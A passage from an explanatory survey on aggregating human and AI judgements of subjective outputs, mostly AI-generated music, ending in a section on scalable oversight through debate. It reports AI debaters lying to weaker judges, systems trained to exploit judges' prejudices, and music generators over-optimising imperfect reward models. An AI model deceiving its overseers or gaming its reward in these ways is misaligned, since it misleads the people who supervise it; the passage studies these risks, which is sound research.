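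Even perfect estimates of the judges' accuracy can give bad results if several judges use the same proxy cue. Suppose five raters always choose the louder clip, and the louder clip is the one in tune 60% of the time. The formula treats their five votes as independent and multiplies the odds by 7.6, although together they contain no more information than one vote. If Ruth is right 88% of the time, her vote multiplies the odds by only 7.3, so the five overrule her whenever she disagrees with them, and the panel is right only 60% of the time.

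A developer can check for correlated errors by seeing whether raters make the same mistakes on clips with known faults. If five raters always fail together, the developer should count them as one judge. Selecting better raters may not remove the correlation, since Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between competence and independence. A training course could make every rater more accurate but also teach them all the same mistake.

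### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can favour a minority's answer without any record of who is accurate. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In the main example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share, so the rule selects "no".

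The theory behind the rule compares a world where Philadelphia is the capital with one where it isn't. Suppose 90% of people would say yes in the first world and 60% in the second. Most people say yes in both, so a majority vote can't distinguish them. People who know both percentages, but not which world they are in, will predict a share between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, "yes" is less popular than predicted, and "no" is right. Prelec and his co-authors prove that with ideal respondents the rule always selects the best answer that the available evidence supports. They also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can guarantee this.

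Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 questions for which people also reported their confidence, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than voting weighted by confidence. These figures imply that confidence weighting alone removed about 15% of the majority's errors, less than half as many as the rule did.

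For the art questions, 20 professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students with no art training estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century works. Both groups tended to guess low. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive art is rare, and majority voting counted that shared knowledge once per person. The new rule removed the bias by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. It distinguished cheap works from expensive ones about as well as the best individuals in each group.

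Whether the rule would work for Tom depends on what he and the other raters expect. Suppose 30% of raters hear the flat notes in clip B and call it flat, while the rest call it in tune.

| What raters expect | Average prediction for "flat" | Actual votes for "flat" | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who hear the fault expect 40% to say "flat", and the others expect 10% | 19% | 30% | Flat |
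| Those who hear it expect 90%, and the others expect 5% | 30.5% | 30% | In tune |
| Those who hear it expect 40%, and the others expect 50% | 47% | 30% | In tune |

The first row shows that the rule can work even if raters who lack the capacity don't know they lack it. It matters more that the raters who hear the fault realise that many others don't. In the second row, the raters who hear it assume that nearly everyone else does too, and the rule fails. In the third, the raters who can't hear the fault don't know what others will say, so they predict an even split. This makes the result worse because, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge, such predictions shift the rule back towards the majority's answer.

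Prelec's team did not test people with known sensory deficits. In their closest test, 25 dermatologists judged photographs of skin lesions. The rule again did better than the alternatives, but dermatologists probably have a good idea of which lesions their colleagues find difficult. Ordinary listeners may know much less about what other people can hear.

The rule is also unsuitable for questions of preference. If more people like clip B than expected, this means people underestimated its popularity, not that it is the better clip.

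### Predicting what someone will enjoy

A prediction that someone will enjoy a song can be right or wrong, even though tastes differ. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) investigated whether other people's opinions can help predict what a person will enjoy. In one experiment, 108 people rated music from many genres. In another, people watched excerpts from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the full films, and watched them a week later. According to IESE's *Taste Test* (2018), an article from Müller-Trede's business school, simple averages of other people's judgements predicted a person's taste accurately in both experiments. The best small crowds had about 10 to 15 members and balanced similarity to the person with diversity.

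Averaging can reduce errors just by making predictions less extreme. Suppose two people's ratings of songs are unrelated, and each person's ratings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Using one person's ratings to predict the other's gives an average squared error of 800. Predicting 50 for every song halves that error to 400, but doesn't help anyone choose between two songs.

In *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022) asked people how much they liked paintings or music and how much the public would like them. The average of a person's two answers predicted other people's ratings better than the person's own liking did. Most of the clear improvement came from less extreme predictions, and the part of the error that depends on the correlation between people's ratings did not clearly shrink.

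Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, used a measure that does require choosing between items. They divided 14,000 people who had rated 100 jokes into groups of 250, and simulated ways of predicting which of two jokes a person had rated higher. When only a few of the person's ratings were available, the group's average rating was among the best predictors. Once about 15 were available, it was better to give more weight to people with similar ratings, or to use only the ten most similar people. With fewer ratings, many of those who seemed similar had probably agreed with the person by chance.

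The whole group's average predicted more than 70% of the choices of people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than chance for people with unusual tastes. It may also predict the latter group's choices poorly in other areas. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that people differ mainly in how close their tastes are to the average, and that people with typical tastes in images also tend to have typical tastes in sounds.

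A song recommendation system could use ratings from similar listeners without knowing why they are similar. Tom would get good recommendations from other people who follow loudness, whether or not they can hear pitch. But if he and Ruth had rated only songs that were in tune, they could seem very similar and still disagree about clip B. The developer would need to include some out-of-tune songs when measuring similarity.

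*Receiving advice on matters of taste* reports that when choosing music, people who sharply distinguish what they like from what they don't prefer the advice of someone similar to them over the majority opinion. This preference is weaker among less discriminating people.

### Keeping groups apart

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) instead trains a model to predict how each annotator would answer. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, and the system combines its members' predicted answers. To decide whether a voice is in tune, a developer could choose only people who pass a pitch test. If the goal is to predict what an audience will enjoy, the developer could also include people who fail the test, in the same proportion as in the audience.

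MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns separate reward models for groups with different preferences, then trains the AI to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Suppose people who hear tuning give clip A a 10 and a compromise clip D a 9, while people who follow loudness give A a 5 and D a 6. The method would choose D. If only 4% of the audience follow loudness, 96% of people would lose a point so that 4% could gain one. The method also requires the two groups' scores to be comparable, which is a serious problem if their sensory ranges differ.

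*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* offers some evidence that discarding disagreement between raters worsens results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers, with about three raters for most answers. They trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings and compared five ways of handling disagreement. In the results below, a more negative number means a greater reduction in toxicity.

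| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it hides who disagreed, so the benefit may come mainly from using everyone's ratings and how strongly they felt. Majority voting is also poorly suited to three people using a five-point scale, because they can easily give three different answers.

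Requiring full agreement may have worked poorly partly because it left too little data. Raters disagreed about some 85% of the answers, which would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 for training. The team measured toxicity with another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment shows that some methods reduced toxicity more by that measure, but not that the resulting models represented minority views better.

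### Whether it is fair to give experts more weight

Giving experts' ratings more weight may be unfair even when the weights are accurate, because it lets a small group decide what everyone else gets. Ali and co-authors argue that experts' technical knowledge should support democratic inclusion, not replace it. This objection is strongest for questions of taste. Suppose 30% of a music service's customers can't hear small tuning errors. They pay the same price as everyone else and have as much claim to songs they enjoy.

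Experts' ratings can predict ordinary people's tastes better than other ordinary people's ratings do. *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of Bordeaux wines by 14 professional critics or publications and 120 amateurs. On average, an amateur's ratings correlated more strongly with a critic's (0.36) than with another amateur's (0.27). Predictions of which of two wines an amateur would rate higher were over three percentage points more accurate when based on critics alone than on other amateurs alone. Combining the two groups improved accuracy slightly further when the predictions used at least five raters.

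The critics had rated 53% of the wines on average, compared with less than 5% for the amateurs. This gave them an advantage that didn't depend on better taste, because it was easier to find out whose tastes resembled theirs. The critics' ratings were also not blind, and amateurs who knew a wine's reputation may have been influenced by it. In Goldstein's blind tastings, by contrast, the ratings of trained and untrained people correlated with price in opposite directions. Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues also cite a study of films in which ratings from a large database of amateurs predicted people's tastes slightly better than critics' ratings did. Some of the amateur wine drinkers also got their best predictions from other amateurs.

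Another reply is that a weighting scheme can be open to everyone. Sebastian Seung, co-inventor of the surprisingly popular rule, told PsyPost that it is elitist because it looks for people with expert knowledge, but democratic because "potentially anyone could be identified as an expert". A pitch test is also open to people without musical qualifications. But someone with a lifelong deficit can't pass it by trying harder, so equal access only partly answers the objection.

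The developer can avoid much of the conflict by giving Ruth's answers more weight than Tom's only on questions that require the perceptual capacity. The developer still has to decide how to balance accuracy and enjoyment, but can do so explicitly instead of through the raters' weights.

### How many raters an item needs

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how the reliability of ratings depends on the number of raters. They converted two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts into speech. Ninety-four people then rated either the written or the spoken answers from 1 to 100, and each version received about nine ratings.

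For a single rater, the reliability, measured as an intraclass correlation, was 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The rows for three and twenty raters below come from this formula.

| Raters per answer | Reliability for speech | Reliability for text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
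| About 9 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Broukhim and co-authors describe reliability as poor with one rater, moderate with three or four, and good or nearly good with nine. These numbers are a useful starting point, but they apply to one set of chatbot answers. Answers that differed more in quality would need fewer raters.

Music may need at least as many raters. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier research in which two raters agreed on about 60% of music comparisons. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair of clips, 72% of people would prefer the more popular clip in each pair. A majority of three raters would then identify the more popular clip 81% of the time, and a majority of nine 93% of the time. A developer who can afford 900 votes could therefore get fairly noisy results for 300 pairs or more reliable results for 100.

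Reliable ratings of one version of an item may not apply to another. People who read the answers and people who heard them preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Some of this disagreement was probably noise, since the two groups agreed more often when the difference between the average ratings was large. But the effect of switching from text to speech also varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. A developer training a voice assistant should therefore ask people to listen to the answers, even if nine people have already rated the text.

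## Evidence from music generators and automatic music judges

Most votes on AI-generated music come from people whose hearing nobody has tested. Developers use the votes to train music generators and to build automatic judges, which can score far more clips than people can. Like Tom, an automatic judge can miss a fault or rely on a proxy cue.

### MusicRL

Google DeepMind's MusicRL was the first music generator trained on human feedback. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (*MusicRL*, 2024) put an earlier generator, MusicLM, on a public website. A user typed a description, received two 20-second clips, and could give a trophy to the better one. The site didn't tell users what to listen for, because the team wanted to learn their overall taste. The team kept only votes from users who had played both clips, which left about 300,000 pairs.

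They trained a reward model on 285,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 15,000, and it picked the user's favourite 60% of the time. Team members then judged 156 of the pairs and also agreed with the users 60% of the time. They contrast this with the 73 to 77% agreement that earlier research found for text summaries.

The reward model therefore seems to predict a user's vote about as well as another person can, although with only 156 pairs the team's true rate could be anywhere from 52% to 68%. A better model might beat 60%, because always picking the more popular clip would match 72% of votes if opinion split in the same proportion on every pair. It would match only 60% if people were unanimous about a few pairs and evenly split on the rest.

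To find out what the users had responded to, the team withheld information from the reward model and also tried predicting votes from two automatic scores.

| Information used to predict the vote | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Full clips and the user's description | 60% |
| Full clips only | About 60% |
| Three to five seconds of each clip | 56% |
| Automatic score for sound quality | 53.3% |
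| Automatic score for match with the description | 51.6% |

Cideron and co-authors conclude that sound quality and the match with the description explain only part of people's choices, and that musicality matters too. That is plausible, but both automatic scores are imperfect, and the analysis did not include loudness. Listeners can tell within a few seconds which of two clips is louder, so some of the votes behind the 56% could be like Tom's.

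The team then trained MusicLM on the users' votes. In comparisons that weren't ties, raters preferred this version to the original 74% of the time. They preferred a version trained on the two automatic scores 83% of the time, and one trained on the scores and then the votes 87% of the time. The team had selected these raters, who were not the website's users, for being fluent in written English and having spent more than six years listening to varied styles of music.

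Cideron and colleagues list this gap between the two groups as a limitation. They had collected users' votes partly because paid raters can differ from users in culture and motivation, so they can't be sure users would notice the same improvement. But the result is also mildly reassuring, because if users had rewarded only a cue that experienced listeners ignore or dislike, training on their votes should not have pleased those listeners.

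The users' votes were also easier to overoptimise than the automatic scores. Overoptimisation began in under 2,000 training steps with the votes, compared with around 10,000 with the other rewards.

### Why people agree only 60% of the time

Very different groups of listeners could produce the 60% agreement that MusicRL reports. The paper interprets this figure as a sign that musical taste is personal, which is a common interpretation of low agreement. Two random listeners would agree about 60% of the time in any of three groups. In the first, everyone hears both clips perfectly, and 72% like polished singing while 28% like it rough. In the second, 45% hear a fault and avoid it, while the other 55% hear no difference and guess. In the third, 72% follow loudness, 28% follow tuning, and the louder clip is always the one that is out of tune.

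Only the first of these is purely a difference in taste, and the MusicRL team had no hearing tests to tell them apart. Making the trophy optional probably helped a little, since people who heard no difference could leave without voting. But someone like Tom would still have voted for the louder clip.

### What newer datasets record about their raters

Music Arena, a public website launched in 2025, collects votes continuously and records more about each one. A visitor describes a song, hears versions by two different systems, and chooses the first, the second, "tie" or "both are bad" (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025, *Music Arena*). Voting opens only after the visitor has played at least four seconds of each version. The site hides the systems' names until the visitor votes. It then rewards a clear choice with a download of the preferred song, which might tempt someone who heard no difference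 to pick one anyway.

The site logs when the visitor pressed play and pause, any written comments, and a scrambled version of the visitor's internet address, which researchers can use to link votes by the same person. The sample log that Kim and colleagues published has no field for hearing, musical training or headphones. The comments are useful, but a listener who doesn't hear that a note is flat won't mention it.

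Data like these can show which system people choose when making music for their own purposes, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The reasons for those choices remain unknown, since a vote from Tom would still look much the same as one from Inés. The population is also unusual, since the team expects it to lean towards Americans and AI enthusiasts.

Other datasets, such as SongEval, rely on recruited raters. It contains 2,399 AI-generated songs that professional musicians scored for coherence, memorability, naturalness, clarity and overall musicality. In *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that every pair of these five scores had a correlation above 0.95. Good songs may be good in all five ways, but the raters may also have based all five scores on a general impression of each song. In that case, a low clarity score is weak evidence that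 the song was unclear.

The CMI-Pref data in *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) come from 31 annotators, whom the paper describes as experts, comparing 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 generators. The annotators chose the more musical clip and, separately, the one that better matched the instructions. They also rated their confidence and wrote a short explanation. Their median listening time per clip was 13.5 seconds, and they often decided before a clip had finished.

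When annotators judged 500 of these pairs again, the new choices matched the original ones 75.2% of the time for musicality, well above MusicRL's 60%. This doesn't show that the annotators perceived music better than MusicRL's users, because they had detailed instructions about what to listen for, and clips from 23 generators probably differ more in quality than two clips from the same generator.

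A reward model that Ma and colleagues trained on these and other ratings matched 78.2% of the musicality votes, slightly more than the people who judged the pairs again. A model can match more votes than a person without having better judgement, because predicting the popular choice avoids any one rater's quirks. This model may also have learned habits that these annotators shared.

### Choosing ordinary listeners on purpose

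Pavlíček, Pavlíčková and Štrausová took a different approach in *When Good Harmony Is Not Enough* (November 2026), a study of chords. They decided in advance to seek everyday listeners, because AI-generated music is meant for a broad audience. Of their 57 participants, 34 had no musical training, 13 had basic training and 10 had informal experience.

Everyone heard six melodies with three accompaniments: chords from a human annotator, from a computer program, and from the same program with a penalty for changing chord. The penalty reduced chord changes from 64 to 19. On a five-point scale of naturalness, the human and ordinary computer versions both averaged 3.52, while the version with the penalty averaged 2.86.

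Most of these listeners had no training, yet as a group they clearly rejected the version with few chord changes. The difference was easy to hear, since in one melody the chord never changed. Seven participants had said beforehand that they preferred fewer changes, but even they scored this version lower than the others for how well the number of changes suited them. People's descriptions of their own taste may therefore be a poor substitute for ratings of actual music.

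The tie between the human and ordinary computer versions is harder to interpret. Participants may have liked both equally, or some may not have heard much difference. But Pavlíček and colleagues wanted to know how good the chords sound to ordinary listeners, and the answer is much the same either way. A developer who wanted to know which chords fit the melody according to music theory would need different raters.

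### One judge trained on three kinds of rater

TuneJury is a reward model for music that combines votes from website users, crowdworkers and professional musicians. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*TuneJury*, 2026) trained it on 17,554 pairs from four sources and tested it on pairs it had not seen.

| Source | Raters | Training pairs | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Crowdworkers | 12,480 | 1,560 | 67.4% |
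| MusicPrefs | Crowdworkers | 2,012 | 206 | 71.8% |
| Music Arena | Website users | 571 | 20 | 80.0% |
| SongEval | Professional musicians | 2,491 | 249 | 90.8% |

The professionals' pairs were the easiest, which may explain why professionals appear to be the most predictable raters in the table. SongEval contains scores for single songs, so the team made pairs from it and kept only those in which the two songs' average scores differed by at least half a point. The other sources include many closely matched pairs. The Music Arena figure comes from only 20 pairs, and accuracy on a separate set of 1,340 pairs was 71.9%.

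A version of TuneJury trained without SongEval data still agreed with the professionals on 81.5% of the SongEval pairs. When the difference between two songs is large, users and crowdworkers evidently prefer much the same things as professionals. Close pairs would be a better test of whether the groups disagree, but the team removed them.

TuneJury gives each clip one score and doesn't account for who voted. Crowdworkers supplied 83% of the training pairs, professionals 14% and website users 3%, so the score mostly reflects what crowdworkers like. These proportions follow from how much data each source had released, not from a decision about the right balance between the groups.

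Two members of the team also judged 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. One agreed with the users on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. The sample is small, but it suggests that two researchers who work on music may share a way of listening that users don't. The users also knew better what they had wanted, because they had written the descriptions.

TuneJury's accuracy fell to 54% on Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after the site added newer generators, then rose to 64% in April. Part of the drop came from scoring all of a new generator's songs too high or too low. When users rejected a song by ACE-Step Turbo Continuous, a new system, TuneJury scored the rejected song higher 74% of the time. The choices had probably also become harder for people, since 35% of the April votes were "tie" or "both are bad".

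### When a higher score comes with worse music

Kim and colleagues also used TuneJury's score to improve three music generators. For two, they adjusted the random noise from which the generator starts each clip. They retrained the third on its own highest-scoring clips. They then used two other automatic measures to check how much the clips as a group differed from a collection of real recordings and how well each clip matched its description.

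| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music (lower is better) | Match with description (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, adjusted noise | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| Stable Audio Open Small, adjusted noise | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| FluxAudio-S, retrained | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 | 0.092 → 0.116 |

TangoFlux, which started with the lowest score, improved on every measure. Stable Audio Open Small scored higher with TuneJury but worse on the other two measures, though its match with the description changed very little. FluxAudio-S moved further from real music as its score rose. When the team retrained it repeatedly with a more cautious setting, even its TuneJury score fell, and by the third round that score was lower than at the start.

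The team attributes this to the usual effect of optimising an imperfect reward. That is probably right, but the other measures are also automatic, and music can differ from a collection of existing recordings without being worse. Listeners would have to compare clips from before and after optimisation to settle the question.

### Testing whether an AI judge responds to the music

Some developers ask a general audio-language model, a chatbot that accepts sound, to rate clips instead of training a special reward model. They usually check its ratings by correlating them with experts' ratings. In October 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested five open models more thoroughly in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, using MusicEval's 2,748 clips and 14 expert raters.

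One expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other experts' ratings across all clips, but only 0.25 among clips from the same generator. Experts largely agree about which generators are good, but agree much less about which of a generator's clips are good. The lower figure matters more for reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a single generator's clips over others.

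Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then ran four tests. In the first, they gave each judge the description but no audio. The judges' quality ratings barely correlated with the experts' (0.01 to 0.05), so their earlier ratings had depended at least partly on the audio.

In the second test, they secretly replaced each clip with another generator's clip for the same description. If a judge responds to the music, its scores should follow the experts' ratings of the replacement clips, not those of the originals. All five judges passed when rating how well the clip matched the description, but only Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni clearly passed when rating musical quality.

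In the third test, the judges compared two clips and then compared them again in the opposite order. A judge that consistently prefers one clip should choose it both times, and so choose a different position each time. A judge that chooses at random will choose the same position half the time.

| Judge | Correlation with experts on quality | Influence of the clip played | Influence of the clip replaced | Chose the same position twice |
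|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 78% |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 25% |

Music Flamingo chose the second clip almost every time. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged its underlying preferences over both orders of the clips, the result matched the experts on 66% of pairs, close to Qwen3-Omni's 67%. The model's strong bias towards the second clip had hidden some information about which clip was better. Leo, who could hear changes in a melody but rarely said "different", had a similar bias towards one answer.

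Qwen3-Omni was the best of the five, but it was less reliable on pairs of SongEval songs, where it chose the same position twice 54% of the time. It also seems to have used the match between the music and its description as a proxy for quality. Its quality ratings followed the experts' ratings of that match more closely than the experts' ratings of quality. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski played it the same clip with the wrong description, its quality score fell by about one point out of five.

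In the fourth test, they reworded the instructions. Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 depending on the wording, and Qwen3-Omni's from 0.13 to 0.31. A developer who tried only one wording could easily mistake the worse judge for the better one. The results also depended on the dataset. Qwen2.5-Omni was the weakest judge of quality on MusicEval but the strongest of the four smaller models on SongEval.

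The audit did not include closed commercial models. Ma and colleagues tested some of Google's on CMI-Pref, where Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 70% of the musicality votes and Gemini 3 Pro matched 65.8%. On MusicEval, Gemini 3 Pro did better, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model is current, and newer ones may do better. Agreement with people also doesn't establish that the models were responding to the music, which is what the four tests were designed to check.

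### Genre as a proxy cue

Presenting each pair of clips in both orders can show that a judge favors one position, but not that it favors one kind of music. When Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni label about 130,000 pairs to create extra training data, swapping the order changed the share of wins for the same set of clips from 52% to 59%. They discarded the pairs on which the model's choice of clip changed with the order and kept 89% of the labels for musicality. This check would not catch a judge, human or automatic, that always picked the louder clip.

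Zhang and colleagues found a stable bias of this sort in the reward model trained on SongEval. Nearly half of the SongEval songs are pop, with an average score of 3.50, while only 67 are jazz, with an average of 2.44. The researchers ran the reward model on two collections of real recordings, each with equal numbers of songs from ten genres. In one collection, pop averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5.

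They then trained a separate program to recognise pop and used its output to measure how much each recording resembled pop. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reward model's scores in one collection and 0.88 in the other. In CMI-Pref, people preferred pop to jazz 46% of the time, but the reward model scored pop higher 62% of the time.

This bias could arise even if every rater heard perfectly and judged fairly. All the SongEval songs are AI-generated, and the generators may have been worse at jazz than at pop. The musicians would then have been right to give the jazz songs low scores, but the reward model would have mistakenly learned to penalize jazz itself. A generator trained on this reward could raise its score by making every song more like pop.

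Zhang and co-authors retrained the model with extra weight on songs it scored badly and a penalty for being more accurate on some genres than on others. Its agreement with people rose from 68.7% to 71.5%, and the bias shrank but did not disappear. Other judges have different biases. For example, Ma's team's reward model tends to score classical, jazz and pop higher than electronic or experimental music. Averaging several judges might therefore cancel some of these biases.

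### Checking a judge when people disagree

Subjective quality has no answer key, so a developer can test a judge by checking whether it predicts how opinion divides. If 70% of capable listeners prefer clip A, the ideal judge gives A a 70% chance of winning. Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury this way. When it gave a clip about a 75% chance of winning, people chose that clip 77% of the time, and when it gave a 97% chance, they chose it 97% of the time. TuneJury is therefore fairly well calibrated to the preferences of its own mixture of raters, including any that rest on shared proxy cues.

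The developer can also alter a recording in a known way and check whether the score changes. TuneJury's average score for eight real recordings fell from −0.10 to −2.62 when the team added noise as loud as the music, and to −0.74 when they played the recordings backwards. But a single high-pitched tone, which isn't music, scored −0.07, slightly above the average of −0.18 for a set of 20 real recordings.

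To test a judge for Tom's deficit, a developer could take a song whose voice is on a separate track and lower the voice by a tenth, a quarter and then half of a semitone, keeping the loudness constant. If the judge's score never changes, the judge may be unable to detect the fault or may give it no weight. To help separate these explanations, the developer could present an audio-language model with the original and a lowered version, in both orders, and ask which has the flat voice. A reward model that outputs only a score can't be questioned this way, so the developer would have to examine its internal workings or train a small detector on them.

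The same recordings could be used to test people. Kim and colleagues already plan to add faults such as noise to some of the songs on Music Arena, to learn which qualities users notice most. If the site sometimes paired a song with a copy that differed only in having a flat voice, the votes could provide some evidence about voters' hearing without a formal test. A visitor who nearly always chose the same version, whether the accurate one or, like Inés, the flat one, would have to be hearing the difference. A visitor whose choices split evenly might not hear it, or might not mind.

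## Overseeing AI work that the human judge cannot perceive

Tom can't hear that the voice in clip B is flat, but he might still judge it correctly if someone who can hear the fault points it out and gives him a way to check. Researchers who work on scalable oversight hope to help human supervisors in a similar way. In their best-known method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who may know much less than either picks the winner.

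### How good the judge has to be

Debate helps only if honest arguments tend to win. Irving and Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that this depends on the judge. A strong judge can follow reasoning she couldn't have produced herself and notice when a claim conflicts with facts she can check. A weak judge may accept anything that fits his prejudices, and AI systems trained to win debates will learn to exploit this. Debate would then improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the verdicts of those below it.

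Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition, and it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They suggest looking for "superjudges", similar to the "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Developers might find them by comparing candidates' judgments with those of experts or of people who had more time to think. Training might produce more of them, since brief training improved forecasters' accuracy for a year or more. That could work for Paul, but Tom needs the evidence in a form he can perceive.

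Even a very capable judge can only guess which debater is right if the judge can't check anything they say. For example, if two debaters see how a coin landed and the judge doesn't, one can say heads and the other tails, and the judge can't tell who is right.

The checkable part can be very small, however. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018), which proposed the method, gives the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below one million, which is more than the judge can count. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to work out whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth throughout, Bob cannot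 win.

### The single-pixel game

Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate before AI systems could out-think people, so they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In their game, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One player tells the truth and the other lies. Both can talk to the judge and draw rectangles to mark parts of the picture. Each can also reveal one pixel per game, and those pixels are the only evidence that can't be faked.

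In one example, the honest player says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. The liar replies that the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Each lie commits the liar to further claims about smaller areas, until the two disagree about the colour of one pixel and the honest player reveals it.

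The honest player usually won, but the games were informal. Irving and Askell warn that human liars have weaknesses an AI might not share. For example, a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human inventing them would struggle to keep up.

A more formal experiment used AI players and images of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a judge to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Each player then claimed that the image showed a particular digit, and the players took turns revealing pixels from the pen strokes.

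| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins if the liar can change the claim | Honest player wins if the liar can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one digit. It didn't come from giving the judge fewer digits to choose between, because in the last column the honest player got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies. The judge still often mistook a 4 for a 9 or a 5 for an 8. The researchers attribute these errors to the rule that players could reveal only pixels from the pen strokes, which prevented an honest player from showing that a stroke was missing.

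### Later experiments with hidden pictures and texts

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, used a judge that could read text but not see images. Pairs of AI models answered questions about a picture and, when their answers differed, each defended its own in a debate. The judge read the models' descriptions of the picture and two rounds of argument, then chose an answer. For comparison, the judge also questioned only one model, an arrangement called consultancy.

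| Model | Its own accuracy | Judge's accuracy after consulting it | Judge's accuracy after its debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

These figures cover only the questions on which the model disagreed with another model. After a debate, the blind judge was right more often than any of the models that could see. But debate was barely better than consulting the best model, so it would have added little if the best model had been known in advance. The judge was also more than four times the size of the debaters, so some of its success may have come from reasoning better about their descriptions.

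In other experiments, the judge has to answer questions about a story without reading it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) distinguishes this kind of gap, in which the debaters have more information than the judge, from one in which they are more capable. Tom's gap is mostly one of information, since he could reason about tuning if he had the facts. A supervisor who has read every line of a program and still can't tell whether it is safe has a gap in capability.

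Debate has had mixed results when judges have little or no access to the story being debated. In an early experiment, judges had a short time to read the story, and debate didn't make them more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that debate did improve accuracy when judges couldn't read the story at all. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the different result to the wider gap between judge and debaters, along with longer debates and the judges' freedom to ask questions. Because all of these changed at once, comparing the two experiments can't show which mattered most.

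Letting the judge see the material directly is better still. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that every AI judge tested did best when it could read the article itself. The weakest judge did better with neither the article nor a debate than with a debate alone.

### Judges who have the evidence but know less

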